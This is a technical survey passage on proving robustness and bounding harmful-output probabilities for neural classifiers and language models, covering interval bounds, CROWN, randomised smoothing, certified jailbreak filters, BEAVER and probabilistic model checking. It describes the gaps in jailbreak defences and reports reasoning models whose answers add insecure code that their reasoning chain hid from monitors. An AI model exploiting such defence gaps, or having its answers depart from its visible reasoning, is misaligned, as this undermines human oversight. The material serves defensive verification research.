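The 5 percent allowance applies to each certificate separately. A team that issues 20 of them should expect up to one to be wrong. To keep the chance of any error among the 20 below 5 percent, the team can limit the risk for each to 0.25 percent. With no observed failures, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to 6/n, so each certificate needs twice as many failure-free trials to support the same claim.

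## Proving that small input changes cannot change the answer

Robustness verification proves that, for one given input, no small change of a stated kind alters the model's answer. It covers far fewer inputs than a certificate over a distribution of prompts, but it allows no exceptions. Suppose the library uses a small language model to sort readers' messages into complaints and other messages. The model correctly files "The reading room was freezing" as a complaint, and the library wants proof that no synonym for "freezing" would change the result.

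Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input *x*, and let S(x) be the set of permitted variants of *x*. The property to prove is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of the original answer minus the highest other score. If the verifier proves that the margin stays above zero throughout S(x), no variant changes the answer. As with metamorphic tests, an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

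For images, S(x) usually contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount, ε. For text, a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its word vector, so S(x) can contain all vectors within a distance ε of the original vector. It can also be a box large enough to hold the vectors of several synonyms, or the set of texts that differ from the original in a few words.

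### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and add a constant. To find the lowest possible result, the verifier takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the rule as:

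lower(y) = W⁺ × lower(x) + W⁻ × upper(x) + b

upper(y) = W⁺ × upper(x) + W⁻ × lower(x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and *b* the constants. If *p* lies between 0 and 1 and *q* between 0 and 2, then 2p − 3q + 1 lies between −5 and 3. The next step is often ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns this range into 0 to 3. The verifier repeats these steps until it has a range for each class score.

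The ranges are sound but often much too wide because, as in the library's balance calculation, intervals do not record that two numbers are related. For x − x with *x* between 0 and 1, they give −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. This happens constantly in networks, because each layer sends the same input to many neurons and later layers recombine the results. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum of the two neurons is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4.

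The error compounds with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter intermediate bounds in a verifier with interval bounds. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in a network with six such layers.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope keeps the connection between numbers that depend on the same input. It represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For example, an *x* between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is the unknown. Subtracting this expression from itself gives exactly 0.

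Layers that only multiply and add keep this form, but ReLU bends at zero. If a neuron's input may be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the bend between two parallel lines and adds a new unknown, e′, for the gap between them. For an input *x* between −1 and 1, the output becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e′, where 0.5x preserves the dependence on *x* and e′ represents the error.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, also uses straight lines but lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the bounds are:

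λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. The result is a linear function of the original input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the input box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

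The calculation ReLU(x) − x, for *x* between −1 and 1, shows how the methods differ.

| Method | Range it computes |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1 |
| CROWN with λ = 0 | −1 to 1 |
| CROWN with λ = 1 | 0 to 1 |

Zhang and colleagues choose λ separately for each neuron. A later version of their method, α-CROWN, searches for the values of λ that give the tightest final bound.

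All these methods are incomplete, so a negative lower bound may mean only that the calculation was too loose. A complete verifier can then split the problem. In the example, it would treat *x* below zero and *x* above zero separately, and the function is a straight line in each part. Each further split can double the number of parts, and deciding robustness exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zhang and colleagues report that an early complete verifier could take several hours on a 300-neuron network, whereas CROWN could bound one with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

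### Why attention is harder

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add a step called attention, in which each token gathers information from the others. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. A function called softmax then turns each token's row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values.

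The scores are hard to bound because computing them involves multiplying two uncertain numbers, whereas in earlier layers the verifier multiplied uncertain inputs only by fixed weights. Suppose a query entry *q* and a key entry *k* both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most *q* and at most *k*. The smaller of the two is the better bound, but it is not linear, so the verifier cannot pass it backwards through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the standard method always uses the same one of these two bounds. They instead use the blend (1 − α)q + αk, which is linear and sound for any α between 0 and 1, and search for good values of α.

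Softmax is difficult because every weight depends on every score. With *K* tokens, the weight of token *j* is e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(s₁) to e^(s_K). By the time a CROWN-style verifier reaches the softmax, it has an interval from lⱼ to uⱼ for each score and a coefficient cⱼ, a bound on how much each unit of weight on token *j* adds to the margin. It then needs the smallest possible value of:

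(c₁e^(s₁) + … + c_K e^(s_K)) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

Earlier verifiers approximated the softmax first and applied the coefficients afterwards. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the whole problem exactly. The expression is an average of the coefficients, weighted by the softmax of the scores. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score always moves the average towards that token's coefficient, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for *K* scores, but the average is smallest when the small coefficients have as much weight as possible and the large ones as little as possible. The verifier therefore sorts the coefficients from smallest to largest, sets the first *m* scores to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends, and finds the minimum among the *K* + 1 candidates given by *m* = 0 to *K*.

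Suppose there are two scores, each between 0 and 1, with coefficients −1 and 1. The three candidates are:

- m = 0, with both scores at 0: (−1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0
- m = 1, with the first score at 1 and the second at 0: (−e + 1) / (e + 1) ≈ −0.46
- m = 2, with both scores at 1: (−e + e) / (e + e) = 0

The minimum is about −0.46. Putting a separate interval around each softmax weight happens to give the same minimum for two scores, but not for three. With coefficients −1, −1 and 1, the exact minimum is about −0.69, while separate intervals give about −1.00. They allow weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.16, although the three must add up to 1.

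No sound method can improve on this minimum using only the coefficients and the score intervals, because some combination of scores within the intervals reaches it. But there may be no real input that produces that combination, because the same words determine all the scores and the values that the weights multiply. The intervals do not record these connections.

### How far these proofs reach

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added their solution to CROWN and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. The models cut each image into 16 patches and treat them as tokens. When the models had to tell only 0 from 1 and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a certificate rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits and the same limit on pixel changes, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

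The ten-digit task is harder partly because the verifier must prove that the right class scores higher than nine others instead of one. Allowing larger input changes also sharply reduces the share of images certified. At an ε of 0.05, the improved verifier certified 26 percent of images in the two-digit task.

Most of these models had little after the attention step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested complete transformer blocks, which have further layers after attention, on pictures of clothing. For each competing class, they kept the better of two lower bounds, one from ordinary CROWN and one from the new method. With an ε of 0.02, the certified share of all images rose from 5.6 to 14 percent for a model that classified about 71 percent correctly. Each model had only one such block, whereas large language models have dozens.

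More tokens also make the problem harder, and a chatbot's prompt can contain thousands. In tests on randomly generated attention problems, the new method certified 18 percent of cases with rows of 4 scores, 0.7 percent with rows of 16, and none with rows of 32 or more. Some of this decline reflects the test cases, because the margins that remained under the strongest attack also shrank.

Liu and colleagues verified deeper models on text. They trained classifiers with one to six layers to label reviews as positive or negative, and also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 140 tasks per model, they let the vector of one word move and searched for the largest distance at which they could still prove that the answer stayed the same. In the six-layer models, optimising α increased this distance to up to 3.6 times that of the standard method.

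With this method, the average movie-review task for the six-layer model took 974 seconds instead of 11. A faster version, which picks one of the two bounds by a simple rule, took about 13 seconds and reached up to 1.8 times the standard distance. The models used a simplified form of normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. These results cannot be compared directly with the digit results, because this study measures a provable distance, while the digit study measures a share of images at a fixed distance.

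Allowing several words to change produces far more variants. If each word in a 20-word message has eight synonyms, there are 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. A box around each word's synonyms covers all these versions in one calculation, but it also covers every point between the synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies classifiers against word substitutions by limiting how sharply their gradients vary. It notes that an earlier interval-based method becomes less effective as more substitutions are allowed.

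Intervals work well even on very long texts for state-space models such as Mamba, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number *h* in the state follows the rule h ← ah + u, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and *u* comes from the new token. If *a* is 0.9 and *u* stays between −0.1 and 0.1, an *h* that starts between −1 and 1 always stays there, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use such stable ranges to certify an answer however many times a stretch of altered text appears before the document.

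The result depends on how the state changes. If each step rotates the state as well as shrinking it, a box has to grow to contain the rotated box. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, inputs of size ε cannot push the true state further than about 4.7ε from zero. The interval bound grows by a factor of about 1.2 at each step and exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps.

Training for the certificate can also reduce accuracy. On one task, small minGRU models kept almost all their certificates while classifying more than 80 percent of documents correctly. Mamba models trained the same way classified fewer than 78 percent correctly in two of three runs. Forgetting may explain some of the minGRU models' success, because after 4,096 tokens they retained no detectable trace of the document. A model that forgets old text is robust to changes in it but would be a poor choice for answering questions about a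 long report.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Verifiers usually keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors and got identical bounds with 34 to 39 percent less peak memory on wide networks. But when they used splitting to get complete answers, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights was no longer enough.

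These proofs may also fail to hold for the running system. The theorems of Xie and Alanwar, and of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, assume exact arithmetic, whereas deployed models round after each operation. Some verifiers round their own bounds outwards, but this does not cover rounding in the deployed model or serving faults such as Anthropic's compiler bug. All these proofs concern a single choice between classes, so bounding the text that a model generates takes different methods.

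### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids calculating through the network. It builds a new classifier, *g*, from an existing one, *f*, by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the answer that *f* gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than *R* alters the answer of *g*:

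R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. *R* is a straight-line distance between inputs, so it limits the total change across all pixels.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and *f* gives the top answer to 90 percent of noisy copies and the other answer to 10 percent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

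The proof is based on the worst case for *f*. Moving the input moves its noisy copies with it, and the probability of the top answer falls most if the boundary between the answers is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. In that case, moving the input by a distance δ lowers the probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ). With the numbers above, this reaches one half when δ is 0.64. The guarantee therefore holds for any *f*, and the tester does not need the weights of *f*.

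In practice, the tester estimates p_A by sampling and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9 percent confidence is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, it is only 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a much larger network than earlier verifiers could handle. They certified correct answers for 49 percent of the images at a radius of 0.5, and each certificate took 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. They certified 12 percent at a radius of 3, and accuracy without an attack fell from 67 to 44 percent.

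The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier *g*, not to *f*, so an organisation that relies on it has to deploy *g* and run the network many times for each input.

### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so versions of randomized smoothing for text hide or remove words instead. The radius is then a whole number. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, defines it as the number of words that can change without altering the prediction.

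Suppose the library's classifier sees only 4 randomly chosen words of a 20-word message, with the other 16 masked, and it answers "complaint" for 90 percent of the random choices. If someone replaces 2 of the 20 words, the answer can change only when at least one of those 2 is visible, which happens 37 percent of the time. The classifier therefore still answers "complaint" at least 53 percent of the time, whatever the new words are. With 3 replacements, the chance that at least one is visible rises to 51 percent, and the guaranteed share falls to 39 percent. That is no longer a majority, so the certified radius is 2 words.

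Masking cannot handle added or missing words, because they change the length of the text. Random deletion solves this problem, because two texts of different lengths may be left with the same words. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of words from longer texts, which can usually lose more without becoming unclear. They tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news, using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the base classifier. Compared with masking and fixed-rate deletion, the average certified radius grew by more than 50 percent, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points.

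They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only roughly five more substitutions, because allowing each additional substitution multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million.

### Certified filters for language models

A filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful is a classifier, whereas a chatbot's response is not a single class. Erase-and-check makes such a filter robust to text added to a prompt. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), the procedure removes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. In its simplest form, it removes up to *d* tokens from the end.

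If an attacker appends no more than *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the request alone. The reported certified accuracies for erase-and-check are 92 and 99 percent with two different filters. These figures depend on how well the filter recognises plain harmful requests, and the certificate does not cover attacks that add more than *d* tokens or reword the request. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) lists success rates of 12.4 and 14.1 percent for two kinds of attack on erase-and-check.

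Checking many versions of a prompt also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, and its errors on different versions were independent, it would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts when checking 21 versions of each. Errors on similar texts tend to coincide, so the real figure would be lower, but users would still notice the increase.

SmoothLLM applies smoothing to the prompt. It makes several copies, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, point out that this assumption rarely holds. They assume instead that the attack still succeeds with a small probability, which they estimate from experiments with known attacks. This is more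 realistic but gives a weaker kind of guarantee, because a new attack may tolerate changed characters better than those tested.

### Distance and meaning

The main objection to these certificates for text is that words with similar vectors don't necessarily have similar meanings. Liu and colleagues concede that the region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. If it contains no other word at all, the certificate is true but doesn't cover any actual word substitution. The region can also contain words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", because they appear in similar sentences and can have similar vectors. A model that gave the same answer for both would then count as robust even when the answers should differ.

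The number of changed words does not reliably measure how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning with a single edit, while a good paraphrase may change every word and preserve the meaning. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

The objection limits which certificates are useful, though it does not make any of them false. It is strongest against a ball of arbitrary size around a word vector. A box built from a list of synonyms is easier to defend, because people can inspect the list. Xie and Alanwar, for example, take up to eight neighbours of each word, using vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Edit distance suits cases where the threat is a few altered words, as when a spammer tries to get past a filter. In each case, someone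 has to check that the permitted changes should leave the answer the same, because the proof cannot check this.

### Proofs from an account of how the model works

The methods so far treat all weights alike. Another approach is to work out what algorithm a model has learned and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Researchers started with very small transformers trained on tasks such as picking the largest of several numbers.

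Suppose a model with one attention layer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Testing every input would take 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. Now suppose inspecting the weights shows that each number's attention score depends only on the number and rises by at least 5 from each number to the next. Checking these increases takes 63 comparisons. The largest number therefore always receives at least 1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98 percent, of the attention. To finish the proof, the verifier must show that the remaining 2 percent cannot change the output to a different number, which takes about 4,000 comparisons, one for each pair of numbers.

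This argument also works for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, but the same comparisons guarantee the largest number at least 89 percent of the attention. The verifier would only have to check that 89 percent is enough.

An account of how a network works describes its real weights only approximately. A proof based on that account must allow for the worst case in everything the account leaves out, and these allowances add up across the network much as intervals do. Nobody has a complete account of how a large language model works, so nobody can build such a proof for one.

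### Extracting weighted automata

Researchers can also replace a model with a simpler one that existing tools can analyse, such as a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states. Each symbol it reads moves it between states, and each move has a weight. Multiplying the weights along each path that reads a text, then adding the products, gives the text's value. Standard algorithms can compare two such automata or combine one with a rule, such as a ban on a certain word.

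Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, give a procedure for a transformer with a single attention layer:

1. They rewrite the attention step as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals.
2. They choose a maximum length and build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for the two joined together.
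3. They approximate the table with one of lower rank, meaning one built from a small number *r* of basic patterns.
4. They read off an automaton with *r* states.

If the table has exactly *r* patterns, the automaton matches the model on all texts up to the maximum length. Otherwise, the error depends on how much of the table the approximation misses.

The first step divides by the total attention weight twice, though leaving out the final division fixes this. It also uses the last token's query from the start, so a machine reading from left to right would have to keep separate totals for every token that might come last.

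The size of the table is a much greater obstacle. It has about 4 million cells for an alphabet of two letters and a maximum length of ten, and about 10³⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of three. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the procedure on a real-world transformer, and they suggest using sampling and approximation to avoid building the full table. They also describe a test that uses only samples of a model's output to judge whether the model behaves like a given automaton, but the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the maximum length.

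## Bounding the probability of a bad response to a given prompt

Robustness proofs vary the input and check that one answer stays the same. For a chatbot, it is often more useful to keep the prompt fixed and ask how likely the model is to respond acceptably. Each complete response *s* to a prompt *p* has a probability, the product of its next-token probabilities, so the quantity to bound is:

P(acceptable | p) = the sum of P(s | p) over all responses *s* that the oracle accepts

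A verifier can't list every possible response, but it can bound the total probability of the bad ones by exploring only the most likely responses. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

### Bounds from part of the tree

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that starts from the empty response, and each branch adds one token. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving a given node.

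Suppose a verifier has explored part of this tree. Some paths have ended in responses that the oracle accepted, and others in responses that it rejected. The remaining sequences are unresolved, because they are unfinished or the oracle has not yet judged them. The probabilities of the accepted, rejected and unresolved sequences add up to 1, because every possible response either is one of the finished responses or continues exactly one unfinished sequence. Therefore:

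lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses

The lower bound assumes that all unresolved responses are bad, and the upper bound assumes that they are all good. The true value lies between the two bounds no matter how little of the tree the verifier has explored, and the gap between them is the total probability of the unresolved responses.

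### How BEAVER explores the tree

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built on this principle, starts with the empty response and bounds of 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
2. If the sequence is unfinished, run one forward pass and add its continuations to the tree. This does not change the bounds.
3. If the sequence is finished, run the oracle on it. Acceptance raises the lower bound by the probability of the response, and rejection lowers the upper bound by the same amount.
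4. Stop when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

Suppose the first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After A, the response ends at once with probability 0.9, and the oracle accepts it. After B, it ends at once with probability 0.8, and the oracle rejects it.

| Sequence picked | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
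|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1 | Forward pass adds A, B and C | 0 | 1 |
| A, unfinished | 0.7 | Forward pass gives "A" as a whole response 0.63 and longer ones 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| A, finished | 0.63 | Oracle accepts | 0.63 | 1 |
| B, unfinished | 0.2 | Forward pass gives "B" as a whole response 0.16 and longer ones 0.04 | 0.63 | 1 |
| B, finished | 0.16 | Oracle rejects | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The unresolved probability is 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.21. A prompt is risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a threshold, here 0.9, and safe otherwise. Even if all the unresolved responses turned out to be acceptable, that probability would be only 0.84, so three forward passes are enough to certify this prompt as risky. If the upper bound were still 0.95, the prompt could not yet be certified as either risky or safe.

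Expanding the most likely sequence first is most efficient. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so a verifier working to a tolerance of 0.15 has to expand the empty response, A and B, regardless of the order. BEAVER expands only these three. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the same holds for every tolerance.

A language model's vocabulary can contain 150,000 tokens, so at each step the program keeps at most the 500 most likely continuations. It adds the probability of the discarded continuations to the upper bound, which makes the bounds wider but still valid.

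The basic algorithm runs the oracle only on complete responses, but the experiments on toxicity and insecure code also stopped extending a response at its first violation, as a safety property allows. In a toy example about shell commands, this shortcut lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83, which changes the prompt's classification from undecided to risky. The shortcut is valid for toxicity because the researchers count a response as toxic if any beginning of it is toxic. For code, they assume that later text never cancels a match with a known weakness. If this is false for some rule, the upper bound could be too low.

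### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The first checked whether a model revealed email addresses from the published Enron archive, the second whether it completed C or C++ code with a known weakness, and the third whether it continued a sentence with text that a classifier rated as toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary test request with instructions designed to overcome the model's safeguards, so the results apply to models under attack.

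The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts at a threshold of 0.9, so a risky prompt has more than a 10 percent chance of producing a violation.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
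| Qwen3, 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model that does well on one task can do badly on another. The smallest Qwen3 model had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity but was certified risky on about a third of the code prompts. For each model, between 40 and 54 percent of the code prompts remained undecided.

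Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once, and 3.5 seconds for email addresses. A full set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that draws complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On email addresses the two were nearly equal, but sampling needed about 13 times as many forward passes. In the example above, 63 percent of samples would be the response "A", and every repeat would use at least one forward pass without changing the bounds. Toxic text is hard for sampling for a different reason. The model can phrase it in so many ways that each complete response adds very little probability,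 while BEAVER can reject a toxic beginning together with all its continuations.

This comparison favours BEAVER because the sampling verifier must also give certain bounds. A tester who accepts 95 percent confidence can count failures instead. If 5 of 10 sampled responses are toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate has a lower bound of 19 percent, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Ten responses of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes. BEAVER averaged 538 on toxicity, although it kept running after reaching a verdict.

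Sampling is also better at confirming that failures are rare. On code, the bounds for the smallest Qwen3 model were about 25 percentage points apart on average, far too wide to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Drawing 3,000 samples with no failures would support that claim at 95 percent confidence. Lowering the tolerance narrows BEAVER's bounds, but each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many forward passes. On code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts for this model from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to 6,100.

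### Answers that depart from the reasoning

People often judge the safety of a reasoning model by reading its reasoning chain, the working it writes before its answer. This is useful only if the answer follows from the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this by fixing a chain and running BEAVER on the answers that could come after it. They sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

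When a chain included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was certified risky in only 5.8 percent of cases for the DeepSeek model and 3.0 percent for Qwen3. The rates were higher for code. When a chain's draft code passed the security check, the answer was still certified risky in 22 percent of cases for the DeepSeek model and 49 percent for Qwen3.

In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. The code result therefore does not mean that the models planned safe code and then wrote something else. Even so, someone who monitors the chain gets no warning of the weakness.

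The verdict also depended on which chain the model wrote. For the DeepSeek model, 9 of the 10 code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound for one chain is therefore weak evidence about the prompt as a whole, so the tester has to sample many chains, which reintroduces statistical uncertainty.

### Limits of the bounds

Responses in these experiments were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so the bounds don't cover violations beyond it. Longer responses are harder to bound because the number of sequences above the tolerance grows with length, especially where the model has many plausible ways to continue. A typical chatbot answer is several hundred tokens long, well beyond the lengths tested.

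BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models and developers checking their own models. The main results apply only to a temperature of 1. When the smallest Qwen3 model always chose the most likely token instead, the number of code prompts found safe rose from 53 to 215, the number found risky fell from 103 to 85, and none were left undecided. Verification also took fewer forward passes. Developers who use a fixed temperature should therefore verify the model at that setting.

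The calculation involves no random sampling, but repeated runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. The server returned slightly different probabilities from run to run, so the bounds are certain only for the probabilities the verifier received.

They also inherit all of the oracle's mistakes. An earlier set of tests used 318 prompts and varied the score at which the classifier counts text as toxic. Raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 243 to 201. All of these verdicts were sound, but each threshold defined toxicity differently.

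### A lower bound on harm

Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of tree to look for very rare harmful responses. Their program adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. Because their oracle checks a safety property, every continuation of a harmful beginning also counts as harmful.

A well-trained model's most likely responses are harmless, so expanding the most likely sequences first would waste effort. The method instead uses 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, collected from an unrestricted model. It averages the tested model's internal values over each group and takes the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. The program then expands sequences that are both fairly probable and close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful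 responses, but the bound still holds because it counts only responses that the oracle has judged harmful.

In one test on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. The guided search proved that their probability was at least 4 in 10 million. If ten million people a day sent that prompt, an average of at least four a day would receive a harmful response. The search also returns the responses it finds, which developers can use in further training.

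A lower bound from this method can show that a prompt is dangerous, but even a very low one can't show that it is safe. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and another prompt, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion. At ten million requests a day, that probability would mean one harmful response in roughly 12,000 years. However, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound from the same budget was 26 percent, and the true probability could be anywhere in between.

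The final phase of the published pseudocode also fails to remove a harmful response from the tree after counting it, so the program could count the same response again. The bound is sound only if the implementation adds this removal.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search and ran it on 50 prompts per task, with a budget matched to BEAVER's on each prompt. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did in every test. For Gemma 3 on toxicity, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47. However, a prompt counted as risky in that test if violations had a probability above 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would normally leave a response with a probability of 4 in 10 million unresolved.

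### Probabilistic model checking

BEAVER evaluates each response as a whole. Model checking, an established technique for conventional systems, can also check properties of the intermediate steps. It represents a system as a set of states with transitions between them, then checks a temporal-logic formula against every path. When each transition has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state, the system is a Markov chain. Text generation fits this description if the state is the whole text so far.

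The formulas are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches probabilities to temporal operators such as F and G. For example, P=?[F toxic] is a query for the probability that the text becomes toxic at some step.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied this to models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, their tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum. It sends the rest to a single end state, which it does not explore further. A program scores each text numerically, for example on its sentiment or its balance of male and female terms.

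In one test, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens. At each step, the tool kept 15 candidate tokens, or fewer if those covered 80 percent of the probability. The text had a 3.65 percent probability of leaning towards male terms at some point and a 0.30 percent probability of leaning towards female terms. Building and checking the model for the male-term figure took more than 13 hours.

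The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the reduced tree. If the kept tokens cover 80 percent of the probability at each step, five steps cover 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and the other 67 percent goes unexamined. The 3.65 percent is therefore a lower bound, and a result of zero for another model does not show that that model lacks the bias.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the same team (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) closed this gap by proving that the true probability lies between the computed value and that value plus the discarded probability, as in BEAVER. Their program can then return to and expand the discarded branches that matter most.

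The experiments used small GPT-2 models with outputs of up to 20 tokens. One model plans the steps for manufacturing a part, and a valid plan has to shape the part before refining and finishing it. A version trained on 10 percent of the data gave the right plan for 99.7 percent of the test parts. That score covers only the most likely plan for each part, but a system that samples its plans may produce others. Model checking could certify at least a 90 percent chance of a correctly ordered plan for only 25 percent of the parts. For a version trained on 30 percent of the data, that share rose to 97 percent.

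The checker found no plans from the first version with the steps in the wrong order. The low figure therefore came from probability that the checker had discarded, and does not mean that the first version often misorders steps. The discarded part could still contain misordered plans.

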